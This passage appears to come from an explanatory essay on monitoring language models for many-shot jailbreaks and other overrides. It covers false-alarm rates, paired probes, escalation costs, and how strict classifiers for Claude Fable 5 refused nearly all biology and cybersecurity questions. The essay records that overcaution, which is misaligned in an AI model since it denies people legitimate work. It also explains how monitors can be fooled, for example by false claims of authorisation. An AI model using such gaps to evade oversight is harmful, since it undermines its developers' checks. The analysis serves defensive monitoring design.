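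New facts, such as a report of an election held after the model's training ended, should change its answers, just as the shop's returns policy did. A company's own rules are harder to judge. A security firm may tell the model that its staff have permission to break into clients' systems, then ask for help doing so. Anthropic points out in its account of its cybersecurity safeguards that such work differs from a real attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. An attacker can type the same claim of permission, so no monitor can tell from the text alone whether the claim is true.

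Among harmless prompts, those that teach a task through many examples look the most like a many-shot jailbreak. Suppose a website gives the model 300 posts labelled "abusive" or "acceptable" and asks it to label the next one. The reply is one harmless word, but the prompt is full of abuse and the model's answers shift along the same kind of curve as in a jailbreak.

The closest evidence on such cases comes from tests by Hu and colleagues, whose harmless look-alikes included discussions of computer security and long conversations that grew steadily more complex. A version of their detector that used only patterns between messages flagged 5.1% of all harmless conversations. When it could also check individual words, it flagged 2.8%. Patterns between messages are therefore informative, but similar patterns appear in ordinary teaching, where each question builds on the last.

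### Separating overrides from ordinary learning

A monitor could avoid most of these false alarms by testing only the commitments that should hold in every context, though it would miss any other change in behaviour. If the model still refuses to give real instructions for making a poison while playing the novelist's murderer, the monitor raises no alarm. The election report and the labelled posts should pass the same test. For the security firm, the monitor could ask the model to attack a company that isn't the firm's client.

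A monitor could also require both a large shift in a probe and a harmful reply before flagging a conversation. Suppose a harm classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and 2% of harmless conversations shift the probe enough to count. If these errors are independent, both occur in only 20 harmless conversations per million. If each check also independently catches 95% of overrides, the monitor would find about nine of the ten overrides per million conversations, and nearly a third of its flags would be correct.

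But the two signs are probably related, since a violent novel could produce both. If a third of the harm classifier's false alarms also came with a shifted probe, there would be 333 false alarms per million, and under 3% of flags would be correct. The result therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which the developer would have to measure. Requiring both signs makes sense only for identifying overrides, because the developer should block a harmful reply even if no shift comes with it.

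There is some evidence that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their activation classifier and a text classifier than between those of two text classifiers. Combining activations and text stopped more attacks than using either alone. But both classifiers are meant to detect harm, so this doesn't test whether adding a measure of shift would help.

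Escalation reduces both the cost and the number of false alarms that users notice. A cheap check reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. If the expensive check costs 1 unit per conversation, and the cheap check costs *c* units and passes on a fraction *r*, the average cost is

$$\text{cost}=c+r$$

In an intermediate version of the system by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. In the final version, the first classifier reads the model's activations, uses almost no extra compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055. This is roughly one-eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving they report.

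Frequent mistakes are acceptable in the lightweight first check because, as Anthropic explains, a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. At these rates, a million queries would produce 55,000 closer looks but only 500 refusals. Escalation could also improve the example monitor. If a second check cleared 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, 10 false alarms and 9 correct flags would remain. This again assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

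The more compute-intensive check runs only on conversations that the lighter check flags, so it can't catch overrides that the lighter one misses. If the lighter check catches 98% of overrides and the other catches 97% of those passed on to it, together they catch 95%. The lighter check therefore has to be very sensitive, even if that causes many false alarms. For long prompts, it could look for features such as hundreds of similar questions and answers, and pass those conversations on for a paired probe.

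### What strict flagging blocks

Some of the most useful things people do with a model involve changing its behaviour or asking about dangerous subjects, and strict monitoring can block both. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it set the model's classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. But some users were affected much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

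Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It also explains that dangerous and beneficial research are hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic argues that launching with a strict classifier was justified because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and holding the model back would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Flagged requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%.

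That answers much but not all of the complaint. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because it was more capable, and the model's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. The application process uses evidence about who the user is, which the text of a conversation can't supply.

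When a prompt overrides a model's training, having the model answer the last request again without the 256 examples would be better than sending everything to a weaker model. The weaker model would receive the same examples and might comply too. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in the stronger model's knowledge.

Removing the examples would usually restore a refusal, but it would ruin the labelling task, where the examples define the labels. The monitor should therefore remove them only when the last request involves a fixed commitment. The website could then keep teaching the model to label posts. A poison-information centre that taught the model from hundreds of real cases might still lose useful answers, and would need a way to prove its identity.
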